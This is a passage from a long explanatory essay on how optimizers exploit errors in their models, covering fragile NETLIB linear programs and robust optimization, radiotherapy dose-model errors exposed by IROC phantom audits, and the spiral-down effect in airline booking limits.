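Some numbers in a linear program are exact because they express its structure. If every tonne that leaves a warehouse arrives at a shop, the coefficient is 1 and needs no measurement. Other numbers are measurements or forecasts, such as the yield of a chemical process. The NETLIB files don't mark the difference, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski counted a coefficient as exact if it was a fraction with a denominator of 100 or less, as they explain in *Robust optimization* (2002). By this rule 1, 0.25 and 2/3 are exact and −15.79081 is uncertain. They call the uncertain coefficients "ugly reals" and argue that these describe technological processes or devices, so nobody knows them to more than three or four digits.

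They also treated every coefficient in an equality constraint as exact. Almost any change to such a coefficient breaks the equality, so altering these coefficients too would have made nearly every plan look fragile.

The rule is a guess about files whose history is mostly lost, and it can fail in both directions. A pound is exactly 0.45359237 kilograms by definition, despite the many digits, and the incorrect figure that misled the workshop was a simple 1.5 hours per bench.

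For each problem, the researchers took the optimal solution from CPLEX, a leading commercial solver, and randomly changed the uncertain coefficients by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution then violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its required value. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) adds that the violation exceeded 100% in six of the 13 and reached 210,000% in PILOT4. A percentage that large can result from a required value close to zero as well as from a large shortfall, so the count of 13 is more informative than the 210,000% maximum.

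The researchers altered the data after the solver had chosen a plan, so each change was as likely to help the plan as to hurt it. Real errors are in the data before the solver runs, and it tends to select plans that those errors make look better than they are. The test therefore measures how much a small error would matter, but it probably understates the harm because it doesn't count errors the solver had already exploited.

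### Small differences between large numbers

How can an error of one part in ten thousand break a constraint by half? Suppose a chemical works can make up to 1,000 tonnes of acid a week. It owes ten tonnes to a customer and turns the rest into fertilizer, its profitable product, using 0.825 tonnes of acid for each tonne of fertilizer. With *a* for the acid and *f* for the fertilizer, the constraints are

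a − 0.825f ≥ 10 and a ≤ 1,000.

The solver's plan produces as much fertilizer as possible. It calls for 1,000 tonnes of acid and 1,200 tonnes of fertilizer. The fertilizer uses 990 tonnes of the acid, leaving exactly ten for the customer. Every figure looks ordinary, and a manager who checks the arithmetic will find it correct.

If a tonne of fertilizer really takes 0.1% more acid, the process uses an extra 0.99 tonnes and the customer's delivery is 10% short. If it takes 1% more, there is almost nothing left to deliver. The error grows by a factor of 99 because the uncertain term, 990, is 99 times the requirement:

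shortfall as a share of the requirement = relative error × (uncertain terms ÷ requirement).

In the two-ingredient chicken feed this ratio was one, because the protein in the maize and the soybean meal added up to the required 22%. A 1% error in both protein figures would have changed the feed's protein by only 1%. The kind of fragility found in the NETLIB programs requires large terms with opposite signs that nearly cancel.

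PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of some of the variables to be at least 23.387405. In the optimal solution only eight terms of the sum are not zero, and multiplying them out exposes the cancellation:

| Coefficient | Value in the solution | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104,958.32 | 104,958.32 |
| −8.598819 | 6,240.49 | −53,660.83 |
| −1.712592 | 14,250.00 | −24,404.44 |
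| −0.401597 | 25,910.01 | −10,405.38 |
| −1.88789 | 3,624.61 | −6,842.87 |
| −0.031883 | 174,397.04 | −5,560.30 |
| −15.79081 | 255.61 | −4,036.31 |
| −1.362417 | 18.20 | −24.80 |
| Sum | | 23.39 |

The coefficient of 1 is presumably exact. The other seven products add up to −104,935, about 4,500 times the required value in magnitude. If all seven coefficients are 0.1% too small in magnitude, correcting them lowers the sum by 104.9, which is 450% of the required value.

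All seven errors are unlikely to push the sum in the same direction, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also drew 1,000 sets of independent random errors of up to 0.1%. Half of the sets broke the constraint, as expected for a binding constraint, and 18% broke it by more than 150% of its required value. Given the figures in the table, random errors of this size give the sum a standard deviation of 35, or 150% of the requirement, and most of that comes from a single term. If the coefficient listed as −8.598819 were really −8.6074, that difference alone would leave the sum more than 50 below the required 23.4.

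The published average violation, 125%, must be an average over only the draws that broke the constraint, because the average over all draws would be about half as large. The 2002 paper mistakenly gives the error behind the PILOT4 figures as 0.01%. An error that small could reduce the sum by at most 10.5, or 45% of the requirement.

Nobody could find this flaw by reading the solution. A value of 14,250.00 for one variable doesn't show that the plan could fail if a coefficient changed in its fourth digit. Solver developers had studied these problems closely for years, but they were checking whether their software solved the stated problem. It did, and Netlib's *LP/DATA README* lists optimal values for PILOT4 from three runs on different computers that agree to eight digits.

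### An antenna that works only on paper

The 2002 paper applies the same test to the design of an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses a weight for each ring, which sets how strongly it contributes to the combined signal. That signal must stay between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions, 77 to 90 degrees above the plane of the rings. The objective is to minimize the strongest signal in the unwanted directions, below 70 degrees.

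With exact weights, the best design has an unwanted signal of only 0.018. Real components never match their specifications exactly, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski simulated 100 antennas whose weights were off by up to 0.1%. The unwanted signal rose to between 97 and 536. With errors of up to 2%, it was between 2,469 and 11,552.

The cause is again cancellation. If errors of at most 0.1% can produce a stray signal of 536, the contributions of the rings in some direction must add up to at least 536,000 when their signs are ignored, yet they cancel to leave 0.018. The plotted signal pattern looks excellent, so a review of the predicted performance would miss the error, although an engineer who inspected the weights might have become suspicious of such large numbers. The first measurement of a built antenna would have revealed the error, but by then someone would have paid for the hardware.

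Another design in the paper involves an omission instead of an inaccurate number. The solver arranges thin bars into a truss, a frame that should be as stiff as possible under one given load. The model contains no other loads, so using material to resist them would not improve the solver's result. A stray load 1% as large as the main one can then produce 17 times as much compliance, the paper's measure of how far the truss yields, as the main load does. This fits the definition of an exploited model error more closely than the NETLIB results do, because the solver used the omission to gain stiffness under the modeled load.

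### The remedy and its price

Robust optimization builds the doubt into the model. The analyst specifies how far each coefficient may be off, and the solver considers only plans that satisfy every constraint for all data within those ranges. For a constraint like the one in the chemical works, this means subtracting a margin equal to the possible error times the size of the uncertain term:

a − 0.825f − 0.001 × 0.825f ≥ 10.

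The solver now sets production at 1,198.8 tonnes of fertilizer instead of 1,200. The works loses 0.1% of its output but no longer risks a delivery 10% short. With many uncertain terms, the margins are added together and the problem is still a linear program. A less cautious version assumes that independent errors partly offset one another, so it calculates the margin from the square root of the sum of squares, as the chance constraints for cattle feed do.

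When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski protected the fragile NETLIB problems against errors of 0.1%, the objective never got worse by more than 1%. A robust truss design was only 0.2% more compliant under the main load, and it also withstood stray loads. The antenna's unwanted signal increased much more, from 0.018 to 0.065 with the less cautious method and 0.110 with the more cautious one, but nobody could have built an antenna that achieved 0.018. Both robust designs keep almost the same performance even with errors of 2%.

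Roos and den Hertog (2018), in *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization*, report from the original study that at 1% uncertainty 27 of the 90 problems had solutions that severely violated a constraint, and that some robust solutions had objectives up to 10% worse. Their summary doesn't define "severely", so the 27 may not rest on the same threshold as the earlier 13. Both figures still fit the earlier ones, because larger errors should have larger effects, and the 13 problems were exposed by errors of only 0.01%, while guarding against errors of 0.1% worsened the objective by at most 1%.

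Roos and den Hertog also ran tests on NETLIB problems. For some, full protection against 1% errors made the objective more than 4% worse, while their milder method guarded against over half of the violation and made the objective only 0.1% worse. For others, no fully robust plan existed. They warn that practitioners may then disregard the robust solution and use the ordinary one. Fixing the flaw therefore worsens the objective only slightly if the data are accurate to three digits, but sometimes considerably if they are accurate only to two.

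Nemirovski writes in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (2012) that Soyster proposed the basic remedy in 1973 and that the field ignored it completely for over two decades. Nemirovski adds that the traditional approach is to ignore data errors of 0.1% or less, hoping that they will do no harm or that small adjustments will fix any problems. As a founder of the revived field, Nemirovski has some incentive to make its history dramatic, and feed researchers were working with uncertain data in the 1960s. Still, a general warning about tiny errors in linear programs came only in 2000, which is hard to reconcile with Grue_Slinky's picture of people who quickly notice where a method fails.

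### Test problems and working models

The study found 13 fragile solutions among 90, but 14% is not an estimate of how often plans in use are fragile, because the library holds what people happened to send in. Netlib describes some entries as real industrial models and others as not, including one about dividing a six-dimensional cube. Contributors sent several problems at least partly because solvers struggled with them, which may favour models with awkward numbers. *Computational Experience with Rigorous Error Bounds for the Netlib Linear Programming Library* (Keil and Jansson, 2006) cites a finding by Ordóñez and Freund that 71% of the Netlib problems are ill-conditioned, meaning that the answer can be extremely sensitive to the data. *Revisiting Degeneracy, Strict Feasibility, Stability, in Linear Programming* (2022) examines hidden redundant constraints in Netlib problems, so some of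 the sensitivity may come from how people wrote the models.

Nothing shows that anyone carried out the 13 fragile solutions, and outsiders often couldn't find out. For example, Istvan Maros, who contributed an industrial production model, told the library that the customer "does not want to reveal the exact meaning".

PILOT4 came from Stanford's Systems Optimization Laboratory. Its name suggests that it is a version of the Stanford PILOT energy/economic model, which was used to compare US policies by their effect on the standard of living. George Dantzig, who devised the vinegar diet, helped lead that project (Dantzig, Connolly and Parikh, 1978, *Stanford Pilot Energy/Economic Model*). If PILOT4 is a version of that model, analysts would have compared its totals between policies, and nobody would have run a factory from its 1,000 variables. Protecting the plan against 0.1% errors changed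 the objective by less than 1%, so a comparison based on the objective could have been sound even though the detailed plan was not.

Defenders of the argument from operations research can also question how much harm a broken constraint does. A shortfall of 104.9 in constraint 372 is 450% of the requirement but only 0.1% of the quantities that flow through it. If the chemical works runs low on acid, it can make slightly less fertilizer and still serve its customer. Robust optimization assumes that people must fix the plan before they know the true data and can't tolerate any violation, but Roos and den Hertog note that these assumptions are often too strict in practice. Adjusting the plan can still reduce profit, though. In a small example in *Robust linear Optimization*, from the manual of the solver company MOSEK, adjusting the plan to the true data lowers the expected profit by 11%, from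 8,820 to 7,843.

The study is therefore good evidence that an optimal solution can have a serious weakness with no outward sign, but weak evidence about harm. There still seems to be no published study that alters the data of a model that a company or public agency actually uses and checks whether its plan survives. *DAOpt* (2025), which deals with optimization models written by language models, still uses PILOT4 as its warning example. Bienstock and Sisson (2026), in *De-risking solutions to optimization problems*, offer a method that either finds a plan with much less risk at a moderate extra cost or proves that none exists. One risk it can handle is the worst violation that errors in the coefficients could cause. But their opening example, a shipping model with over 400,000 variables, illustrates a different danger: the ten busiest combinations of route link and time carry about 40% of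 the weight shipped.

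## Radiotherapy plans checked by physical measurement

Optimization software also produces radiotherapy plans, which hospitals use to treat patients. Since 2001 an outside laboratory has measured the radiation that hospitals deliver to a dummy patient, and its audits now cover thousands of plans.

### How software chooses the beams

A radiotherapy machine aims X-rays at a tumour from several directions. The rays also damage the healthy tissue they cross, so the planner wants a high dose in the tumour and low doses in the organs around it. In intensity-modulated radiotherapy, metal leaves slide in and out of the beam so that some parts of it deliver more radiation than others.

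In older planning methods, a planner picked a few beams from experience, calculated the dose, adjusted the beams and tried again. *Intensity modulated radiotherapy* explains that the newer method works in reverse. The planner specifies the dose wanted in the tumour and the dose each organ can tolerate, and the software calculates the beam intensities.

*Improving Observed Decisions Quality using Inverse Optimization* (2024) sets this out as a problem in operations research. The software divides the body into small cubes, called voxels, and calculates

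dose in voxel i = sum over all beams b of D_ib × w_b,

where w_b is the intensity of beam b and D_ib is the dose that one unit of that beam delivers to voxel i. The optimizer chooses the intensities. The paper calls the table of D values "known", but nobody can measure it throughout a patient's body. A dose model calculates it from a scan of the patient and a description of the machine, and the optimizer takes the result as given.

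Accurate dose models are slow, and an optimizer has to recalculate the dose repeatedly. According to *On the quantification of the dosimetric accuracy of collapsed cone convolution superposition*, planning systems therefore typically use a fast "pencil beam" model for the intermediate steps. Such models are least reliable where tissue density changes sharply, as it does around a tumour in the lung. The usual benchmark for dose models is Monte Carlo calculation, which simulates the paths of individual particles.

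### Convergence error

Jeraj, Keall and Siebers (2002) distinguished two effects of an inaccurate dose model. The model miscalculates the dose that the chosen plan will deliver, which is a systematic error. It can also lead the optimizer to choose a different plan than it would have with accurate doses, which they call convergence error.

Suppose a tumour needs 50 gray (the unit of radiation dose) and two beams can reach it, one through lung and one through solid tissue. The dose model predicts that each beam gives the tumour 1 gray per unit of intensity, and that the spinal cord gets 0.20 gray per unit from the lung beam and 0.21 from the other. To spare the cord, the optimizer uses only the lung beam, at 50 units, for a predicted cord dose of 10 gray.

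If the lung beam actually delivers only 0.9 gray per unit to the tumour, the tumour receives 45 gray instead of 50, a systematic error of 5 gray. The planner can correct this by raising the intensity to 55.6 units, but the cord then receives 11.1 gray. The beam through solid tissue would have delivered 50 gray to the tumour and only 10.5 to the cord. The extra 0.6 gray to the cord is the convergence error, which remains after the planner corrects the tumour dose.

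Here the optimizer chose the lung beam because the model overstated its value, so this is an exploited model error. Convergence error is a slightly wider term, since it also covers cases where the optimizer passes over a good plan because the model understates its value.

Dogan, Siebers and colleagues (2006), in *Improving IMRT dose accuracy via deliverable Monte Carlo optimization*, measured both effects in ten patients with head and neck cancer. They made a plan with a faster model, recalculated the dose by Monte Carlo, and then made a new plan with Monte Carlo inside the optimizer. The dose reaching at least 98% of the tumour was 1.9% to 4.9% lower than the faster model had predicted. The new plans raised this dose by 0.9% to 7.0% and lowered the dose to the spinal cord by up to 7.0%, but increased the dose to one of the salivary glands.

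The problem is worse in the lung. Guida, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving VMAT dose calculation accuracy and planning quality* that Jeraj and colleagues found larger errors of both kinds in lung plans when they switched to a pencil beam model. Guida and colleagues made two plans for each of 50 lung patients, one with an older fast model in the optimizer and one with its replacement, and recalculated both with a more accurate model. The older model had overstated the dose reaching 95% of the target by 2.5% on average and by as much as 11.4%. Sixteen of its plans fell below the hospital's quality threshold, compared with five made with the replacement. The two sets of plans also came from different versions of the optimizer, which may explain part of the difference.

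One of these patients had a tumour overlapping the ribs. The older model's plan gave 95% of the target at least 47 gray instead of the prescribed 50. Scaling the plan up by about 6% corrected the shortfall but raised the peak dose to the ribs from 56.4 to 59.9 gray, above the limit of 57. The newer model's plan reached 50.6 gray without scaling and spared the ribs better.

*Dosimetric impact of intermediate dose calculation for optimization convergence error* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2016) tested a remedy, inserting a more accurate dose calculation partway through the optimization. The extra calculation made almost no difference in a simulated block of uniform water. When the target overlapped an air cavity, it raised the share of the target receiving at least 95% of the prescribed dose from 37% to 100%. In five lung patients the average share rose from 65% to 96%, and in 15 head and neck patients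 it stayed at 83%.

All these comparisons are between calculations. A hospital that uses an accurate model for its final calculation will see the shortfall before treating anyone, although Guida and colleagues note that a busy clinic may accept a second-best plan for lack of time. Earlier patients did not always have this protection. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2015) report in *Dose differences in intensity-modulated radiotherapy plans calculated with pencil beam and Monte Carlo* that early plans for focused, high-dose treatment of lung cancer relied on the pencil beam model. A reviewer has little reason to object to a plan that meets all its goals, and *Developing and evaluating stereotactic lung RT trials* found that simple models often make those goals easier to meet, even though the tumour may receive a significantly different dose.

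### A dummy patient in the post

The Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core in Houston (IROC Houston) checks hospitals that want to join certain clinical trials. Under its *ACNS2321 requirements*, for example, hospitals using intensity-modulated treatment in that trial must irradiate a head and neck phantom, a body-shaped plastic dummy.

*Is It Feasible to Tighten the Criteria for IROC's Anthropomorphic Phantoms?* describes the procedure. IROC Houston posts the hospital a phantom containing model tumours and organs, small dose meters, and film that records the pattern of the dose. Hospital staff fill it with water, scan it, plan a treatment and irradiate it as they would a patient. They then send it back, and IROC Houston compares the measured dose with the dose the hospital predicted. For the head and neck phantom, the two must agree to within 7%, or to within 4 millimetres where the dose changes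 steeply.

Nearly 28% of hospitals failed at the first attempt early in the programme, according to *IMRT credentialing for prospective trials using institutional virtual phantoms*. *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials* covers 1,139 irradiations at 763 institutions from 2001 to 2011, of which 929 passed, with the pass rate rising from about 69% to 91% over the decade. Tightening the tolerance from 7% to 5% would have cut the overall pass rate from 82% to 69%, so many of the passing plans were off by between 5% and 7%. Some hospitals irradiated the phantom several times, so these pass rates are per attempt.

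The improvement then stopped. In *Characterizing the interplay of treatment parameters and complexity*, Mehrens, Molineu and colleagues (2023) found that the overall pass rate stayed the same across 1,542 irradiations between 2012 and 2020. In *IROC phantoms accurately detect MLC delivery errors*, Edward, Pollard-Larkin and colleagues (2025) reported a current pass rate of about 92% for the head and neck phantom and an average of about 83% for the spine phantom. The spine rate was 78% in the years covered by *Dose calculation errors as a component of failing IROC lung and spine phantom irradiations*.

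| Phantom and type of radiation | Period | Irradiations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Head and neck, X-rays | 2001–2011 | 82% |
| Head and neck, X-rays | 2012–2020 | about 92% |
| Spine, X-rays | 2013–2019 | 78% |
| Moving lung, X-rays | 2013–2019 | 85% |
| Six body sites, protons | 2009–2024 | 76% |

*Trends and Challenges* (Duan, Mehrens and colleagues, 2026) analysed 402 irradiations at 57 centres that treat patients with protons instead of X-rays. Tolerances for the dose meters ranged from 5% to 8%, depending on the phantom. The pass rate was 97% for the brain phantom but 63% for the lung and 57% for the liver, the two phantoms that can move to imitate breathing. Two-thirds of the centres failed at least one phantom, and pass rates did not improve significantly over the 15 years studied.

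### Errors in the planning system

A failed audit shows that the predicted and measured doses disagree, but not why. In *Treatment Planning System Calculation Errors*, Kerns, Stingo and colleagues (2017) recalculated 259 head and neck irradiations with an independent system. They counted a hospital's calculation as considerably wrong if their recalculation was closer to the measured dose by 2% on average or by 3% at a single point.

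By this standard, the recalculation found that 45 of the 259 calculations (17%) were considerably wrong. Only 13 of these were among the 19 that failed the audit. The other 32 passed, partly because the audit's 7% tolerance is much looser.

Kerns and colleagues were surprised that their system was also more accurate on average than the hospitals' systems. Their system used reference data for common classes of machine, whereas each hospital had set up its planning system for its own machine. Errors in a hospital's description of its machine can persist, because the hospital uses the same description for patient after patient.

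In addition to the audit, hospitals commonly check each patient's plan before treatment by delivering it to a simple test object and comparing the measured dose with a calculation. *A six-year review of more than 13,000 patient-specific IMRT QA results* (Pulliam, Followill and colleagues, 2014) covers a hospital where the dose at one point had to be within 3% of the calculation. On film, 90% of the points had to agree to within 5% or 3 millimetres.

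*Institutional patient specific IMRT QA does not predict unacceptable plan delivery* (Kry et al., 2014) compared hospitals' own checks with audit results for 855 irradiations. The checks flagged only 2% to 18% of the plans that failed the audit, depending on how the researchers interpreted the results. The figure ranged from 3% to 54% across different checking methods. No pass mark caught most bad plans without also rejecting many good ones.

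One reason is that common checks recalculate the plan for a uniform slab of plastic, which contains no bone or air cavities and isn't shaped like a patient, as *Development and evaluation of an end-to-end test for head and neck IMRT* points out. A dose model that is accurate for the slab can therefore still be wrong for the patient.

Missed calculation errors don't fully explain these low figures. Some audits fail because someone put the phantom in the wrong position, which a separate check on a slab could not reveal. Sun Nuclear, a company that makes checking equipment, replied to Kry in *Addressing Misconceptions on IMRT QA*. It defends measurement as a way to verify that the machine can deliver the plan as intended. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether a hospital's dose model is right. In *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods*, which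 covered 339 phantom results, a second calculation predicted audit failures better than the hospitals' measurements did.

### Exploited errors and ordinary errors

An optimizer may not have exploited all of these errors. If a machine delivers 5% less radiation than the staff believe, every plan falls short by 5%, so the error can't affect which plan the optimizer chooses. The optimizer usually can't exploit a misplaced phantom either, because it has finished by the time someone puts the phantom on the table.

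A dose model error can favour some plans over others. Suppose the model treats every gap between opposing leaves as half a millimetre wider than it is. This overstates the radiation through a 50-millimetre gap by 1% and through a 5-millimetre gap by 10%. Plans with narrow gaps then look better than they are, and the optimizer may choose them for that reason, much as in the optimizer's curse. Edward and colleagues report from earlier work that the settings describing the leaves were critical to accurate dose delivery.

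The audits separate calculation errors from other errors fairly well. In *Examining credentialing criteria and poor performance indicators*, a study of the head and neck phantom, Carson, Molineu and colleagues attributed most failures to systematic differences between the planned and delivered dose. Positioning errors caused at least 80% of the failures that appeared only on the film.

*Using Phantom Results to Quantify Treatment Error Among the Radiation Oncology Community* (Edward, Peterson and colleagues, 2022) examined deviations above 3.2%. Calculation errors accounted for 48% of the deviation in head and neck phantoms and 40% in spine phantoms. Adding errors in machine output and in delivery raised the explained share to about 70% in both. In lung phantoms, the three causes together explained only 21% of the deviation, and machine output was the largest contributor.

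Delivery errors alone can also be large enough to make a plan fail an audit. In the 2025 study, Edward and colleagues deliberately moved leaves out of position. Random shifts of up to 2 millimetres changed the average dose to the head and neck target by at most 2.8%, but opening the whole bank of leaves by 2 millimetres changed it by up to 8%.

Nobody seems to have separated exploited calculation errors from other calculation errors. In the sample studied by Kerns and colleagues, 68% of the failures involved a calculation error, so judging from the recalculation alone, exploitation could have contributed to anywhere from none to about two-thirds of the failures.

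An optimizer that exploits a dose model should tend to choose plans whose tumour dose the model overestimates. In the proton audits, 16 of the 22 failures on the dose meters were underdoses. This is consistent with exploitation but doesn't establish it, because Duan and colleagues conclude that planning systems tend to overestimate the dose in mixed tissue, and such a bias would produce the same pattern even if someone had chosen the beams by hand.

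Optimizers can also produce complex plans with many small, irregular openings, for which the dose is harder to calculate. Mehrens and colleagues found that measures of complexity strongly predicted failure, although the relationship depended on the details of treatment. Glenn, Hernandez and colleagues had earlier reported the opposite in *Treatment plan complexity does not predict IROC Houston anthropomorphic head and neck phantom performance* (2018). Even if complex plans do fail more often, the optimizer may have chosen them for their real advantages.

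A direct test would adapt the method of Dogan and colleagues. IROC Houston could correct a failing hospital's dose model, rerun the optimizer with the same goals, and irradiate the phantom with both plans. If the new plan still did better after the hospital rescaled the old one to the right tumour dose, the faulty model had led the optimizer to a worse plan.

### Who found the errors

On this evidence, medical physicists can reasonably say that their field polices itself. They run the audit, publish its failure rates and have built a system for tracing the causes, and the head and neck pass rate rose by more than 20 percentage points in ten years. The phantom also seems to be a fair test of ordinary practice, since *Is the Imaging Radiation Oncology Core Head and Neck Credentialing Phantom an Effective Surrogate?* (2025) concludes that it is a suitable stand-in for treatments elsewhere in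 the body.

But the audit found these errors by measuring the dose, not because anyone thought a plan looked odd. Every hospital that failed had made the plan itself and delivered it in a test it wanted to pass, and its own checks had usually found no problem. Kerns and colleagues add that failing hospitals received no specific information to help them find and correct the error. Tracing it took a separate recalculation.

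*Radiation therapy deficiencies identified during on site dosimetry visits* reports similar findings from IROC Houston's inspections of 409 institutions between 2000 and 2014. The inspectors found poor machine descriptions in planning systems, which the hospitals had missed because their routine machine checks did not cover planning-system data.

The audit may also miss hospitals that never apply to join a trial, and those that do apply know that someone will check their phantom results. The audit's failure rates could therefore understate the problem elsewhere, though no figures show by how much.

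It is much less clear how many patients these errors harmed. The audits measure dose, not cures or side effects, and a 7% discrepancy in a phantom can't be converted directly into a change in either. Doctors also learn from experience which prescriptions work, so a dose model that always overstates the tumour dose by the same amount may do little harm as long as everyone keeps using it. *Developing and evaluating stereotactic lung RT trials* therefore advises hospitals to fit their prescriptions to the dose model they use. A hospital that adopts a more accurate model but keeps its old prescription will give patients a higher dose than the one its doctors have experience with.

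## Airline booking limits whose results seemed to confirm a wrong forecast

The radiotherapy audits exposed errors because the measured dose differed from the predicted one. An airline can similarly compare the number of full-fare passengers it forecast for a flight with the number it carried. But the airline uses the forecast to decide how many cheap seats to offer, and the number of cheap seats affects how many people pay full fare, so a wrong forecast can produce sales that match it.

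### Littlewood's rule

Holidaymakers tend to book early and look for low fares, while business travellers book late and will pay more. An airline that sells every seat cheaply has none left for business travellers, but if it holds back too many, some fly empty. The protection level is the number of seats it holds back for full-fare passengers.

Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC proposed a rule for choosing this number in 1972. Selling a seat at the low fare brings in that fare for certain. Protecting the seat brings in the high fare, but only if enough full-fare passengers turn up. Protecting one more seat, the y-th, therefore pays as long as

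high fare × P(full-fare demand ≥ y) > low fare.

The airline should stop protecting seats for full-fare passengers when the chance of filling one more at full fare falls to the low fare divided by the high fare. Suppose full-fare demand is normally distributed with a mean of 30 passengers and a standard deviation of 10. If the fares are $400 and $100, the cutoff is 25% and the airline protects about 37 seats. If the low fare is $280 instead, the cutoff is 70% and the airline protects about 25 seats.

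Peter Belobaba of MIT later extended the rule to several fares, and airlines adopted it widely. In *Optimization of mixed fare structures*, Fiig, Isler and colleagues cite an estimate that such systems raised airlines' revenue by 4% to 6%.

The rule assumes that demand for full-fare tickets is the same whether or not cheap seats are available. Ticket restrictions once made this roughly true. *Airline Revenue Management*, a 2008 lecture by Belobaba, cites American Airlines' return fares between Boston and Seattle in October 2001. The cheapest cost $458, but the passenger had to book 21 days ahead and stay over a Saturday night. An unrestricted economy ticket cost $2,262, and few business travellers could avoid paying close to that.

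Some passengers who would pay full fare buy a cheap ticket when one is available. Each time, the airline loses a full-fare sale, but the model leaves out this loss. The model therefore overstates the profit from opening cheap seats. The omission is an exploited model error because it leads the rule to open too many of them.

### How the forecast sinks

The airline also updates its forecast from its own sales. When flexible passengers buy cheap seats, recorded full-fare sales fall. The system then forecasts lower full-fare demand and protects fewer seats on the next flight, which lets more passengers buy cheaply. Boyd, Kambour and Tama simulated this spiral-down effect for a conference in 2001, and Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) analysed it mathematically in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*.

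*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, a student thesis (Eijken, 2009), works through an example modelled on theirs. A plane has 60 seats, and 50 passengers want to travel on each flight. All of them would pay $400, but they take a $100 ticket if one is available. The airline starts by protecting all 60 seats for full-fare passengers, which is ideal because all 50 pay $400 and only ten seats stay empty. It records a demand of 50, so on the next flight it protects 50 seats and offers the other ten at $100 to fill them. Ten of the usual passengers buy the cheap tickets, and the airline records a full-fare demand of 40.

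With these fares, Littlewood's rule sets the protection level at the 75th percentile of all demand figures recorded so far. Three figures of 40 are enough to lower the level, but one is not.

| Flights | Seats protected | Full-fare sales | Cheap sales | Revenue per flight | Revenue lost per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | $20,000 | $0 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | $17,000 | $3,000 |
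| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | $14,000 | $6,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | $5,000 | $15,000 |

From the second row on, each stage lasts four times as long as the one before, because the airline needs more and more low figures to outweigh its older records. On a daily flight, the loss would reach 75% within nine months. Any airline would notice a loss that large, but the example is extreme because every passenger in it is flexible.

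### Forecasts that come true

While the forecasts are falling, checking them against results suggests the wrong correction. Before the fifth flight, the average recorded demand is 42.5, but only 30 people then pay full fare. An analyst would conclude that the forecast was too high and lower it, although all 50 passengers would have paid $400. By flight 1,025, the average has dropped to 3.3 and nobody pays full fare, so the forecast nearly matches the result.

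If 60 passengers want the 60 seats, sales match the forecast exactly, and Eijken finds that the protection level never changes. Suppose the airline begins by protecting 20 seats for full-fare passengers. Forty passengers buy cheap tickets and the other 20 pay full fare, as forecast, and every later flight gives the same result. The airline earns $12,000 a flight when it could earn $24,000. If it had begun by protecting 45 seats, it would have sold 45 at full fare and earned $19,500, and that forecast would also have been exactly right.

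An airline's full-fare sales depend on its forecast, because the forecast determines how many seats it protects for full-fare passengers. Two airlines with identical passengers can therefore hold different forecasts and each find that its sales match. Wald's returning planes posed a similar problem, since the same bullet holes fitted two opposite explanations. A laboratory test of feed avoids this problem because the protein content doesn't depend on what the feed maker expected. An airline would discover the demand its forecast missed only by protecting more seats on some flights than the forecast called for.

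### What the 2006 paper proves

Cooper and colleagues attribute the error to treating the recorded figures as demand that booking limits don't affect, rather than to poor forecasting. They assume a forecasting method that would converge to the right distribution if the recorded figures stabilized. Their theorems give conditions under which the protection level converges, often downwards. Eijken restates several of these theorems.

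If there are fewer passengers than seats, the protection level reaches zero after a finite number of flights. If there are more passengers than seats, it rises until everyone on board pays full fare. Both results hold when every passenger is flexible, demand is the same on every flight, and the airline counts everyone who asks for a ticket.

Another theorem assumes that recorded full-fare demand varies normally around the current protection level, with a known spread. The protection level then spirals down if the low fare is more than half the high fare, and up if it is less. The earlier example shows why. With fares of $400 and $280, the rule protected 25 seats although demand averaged 30. If the airline then records about 25 full-fare passengers, its average forecast drifts down towards 25, and the rule protects fewer than 25 seats. If recorded demand instead follows an exponential distribution,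 the threshold ratio of low fare to high fare is 1/e, or about 0.37. Eijken considers ratios above both thresholds realistic.

The theorems establish that more data can make decisions worse, but they don't imply that every airline with the wrong model will spiral down, and they leave out any staff who override the system. In an earlier summary under the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) describe a flight with 100 seats and a low fare worth 70% of the high one. On average, 50 passengers want only the low fare, 50 will take either and 50 want only the high fare. The best policy is to protect 95 seats for the high fare. If the airline used its faulty model once and never updated it, it would protect 70 seats and, given these numbers, lose about 6% of the best possible revenue. With updating, the number of protected seats falls to zero over roughly 2,000 flights, and the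 loss grows to about a quarter.

### How airlines noticed and what they changed

Kleywegt and colleagues wrote in 2004 that some practitioners knew of the effect. According to Eijken, the 2006 paper added that revenue managers were usually unaware of it. Nobody seems to have published an account of how an airline first discovered it.

The error became harder to miss after 2000, when low-cost airlines sold tickets with few restrictions and older airlines matched them. By May 2004, the cheapest return fare on Alaska Airlines between Boston and Seattle required a stay of only one day, and unrestricted economy cost $929. Fiig and colleagues write that the old assumption went from "questionable yet tolerable" to almost completely invalid. Belobaba describes the visible sign as fuller planes with a lower yield, or revenue per passenger-mile. Even this sign was ambiguous, because competition from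 low-cost airlines would have lowered yields under a perfect booking system too. Some airlines stopped trusting their software and went back to rules of thumb.

Researchers repaired the forecast and the optimization separately. Hybrid forecasting divides passengers into those who want a particular kind of ticket and those who buy the cheapest one available, and estimates how many of the second group would pay more if the cheap fares closed. Fare adjustment changes the value the optimizer assigns to each fare. Fiig and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-seat plane and six unrestricted fares from $1,200 down to $200. At $1,200 the airline sells about 31 tickets. Opening the $1,000 fare attracts another 11 passengers, but the first 31 now pay $200 less each, so each new passenger adds only $428 in revenue. Each new passenger adds $28 at the $600 fare and loses the airline $172 at the $400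 fare. With these adjusted values, the old optimization software closes every fare below $600.

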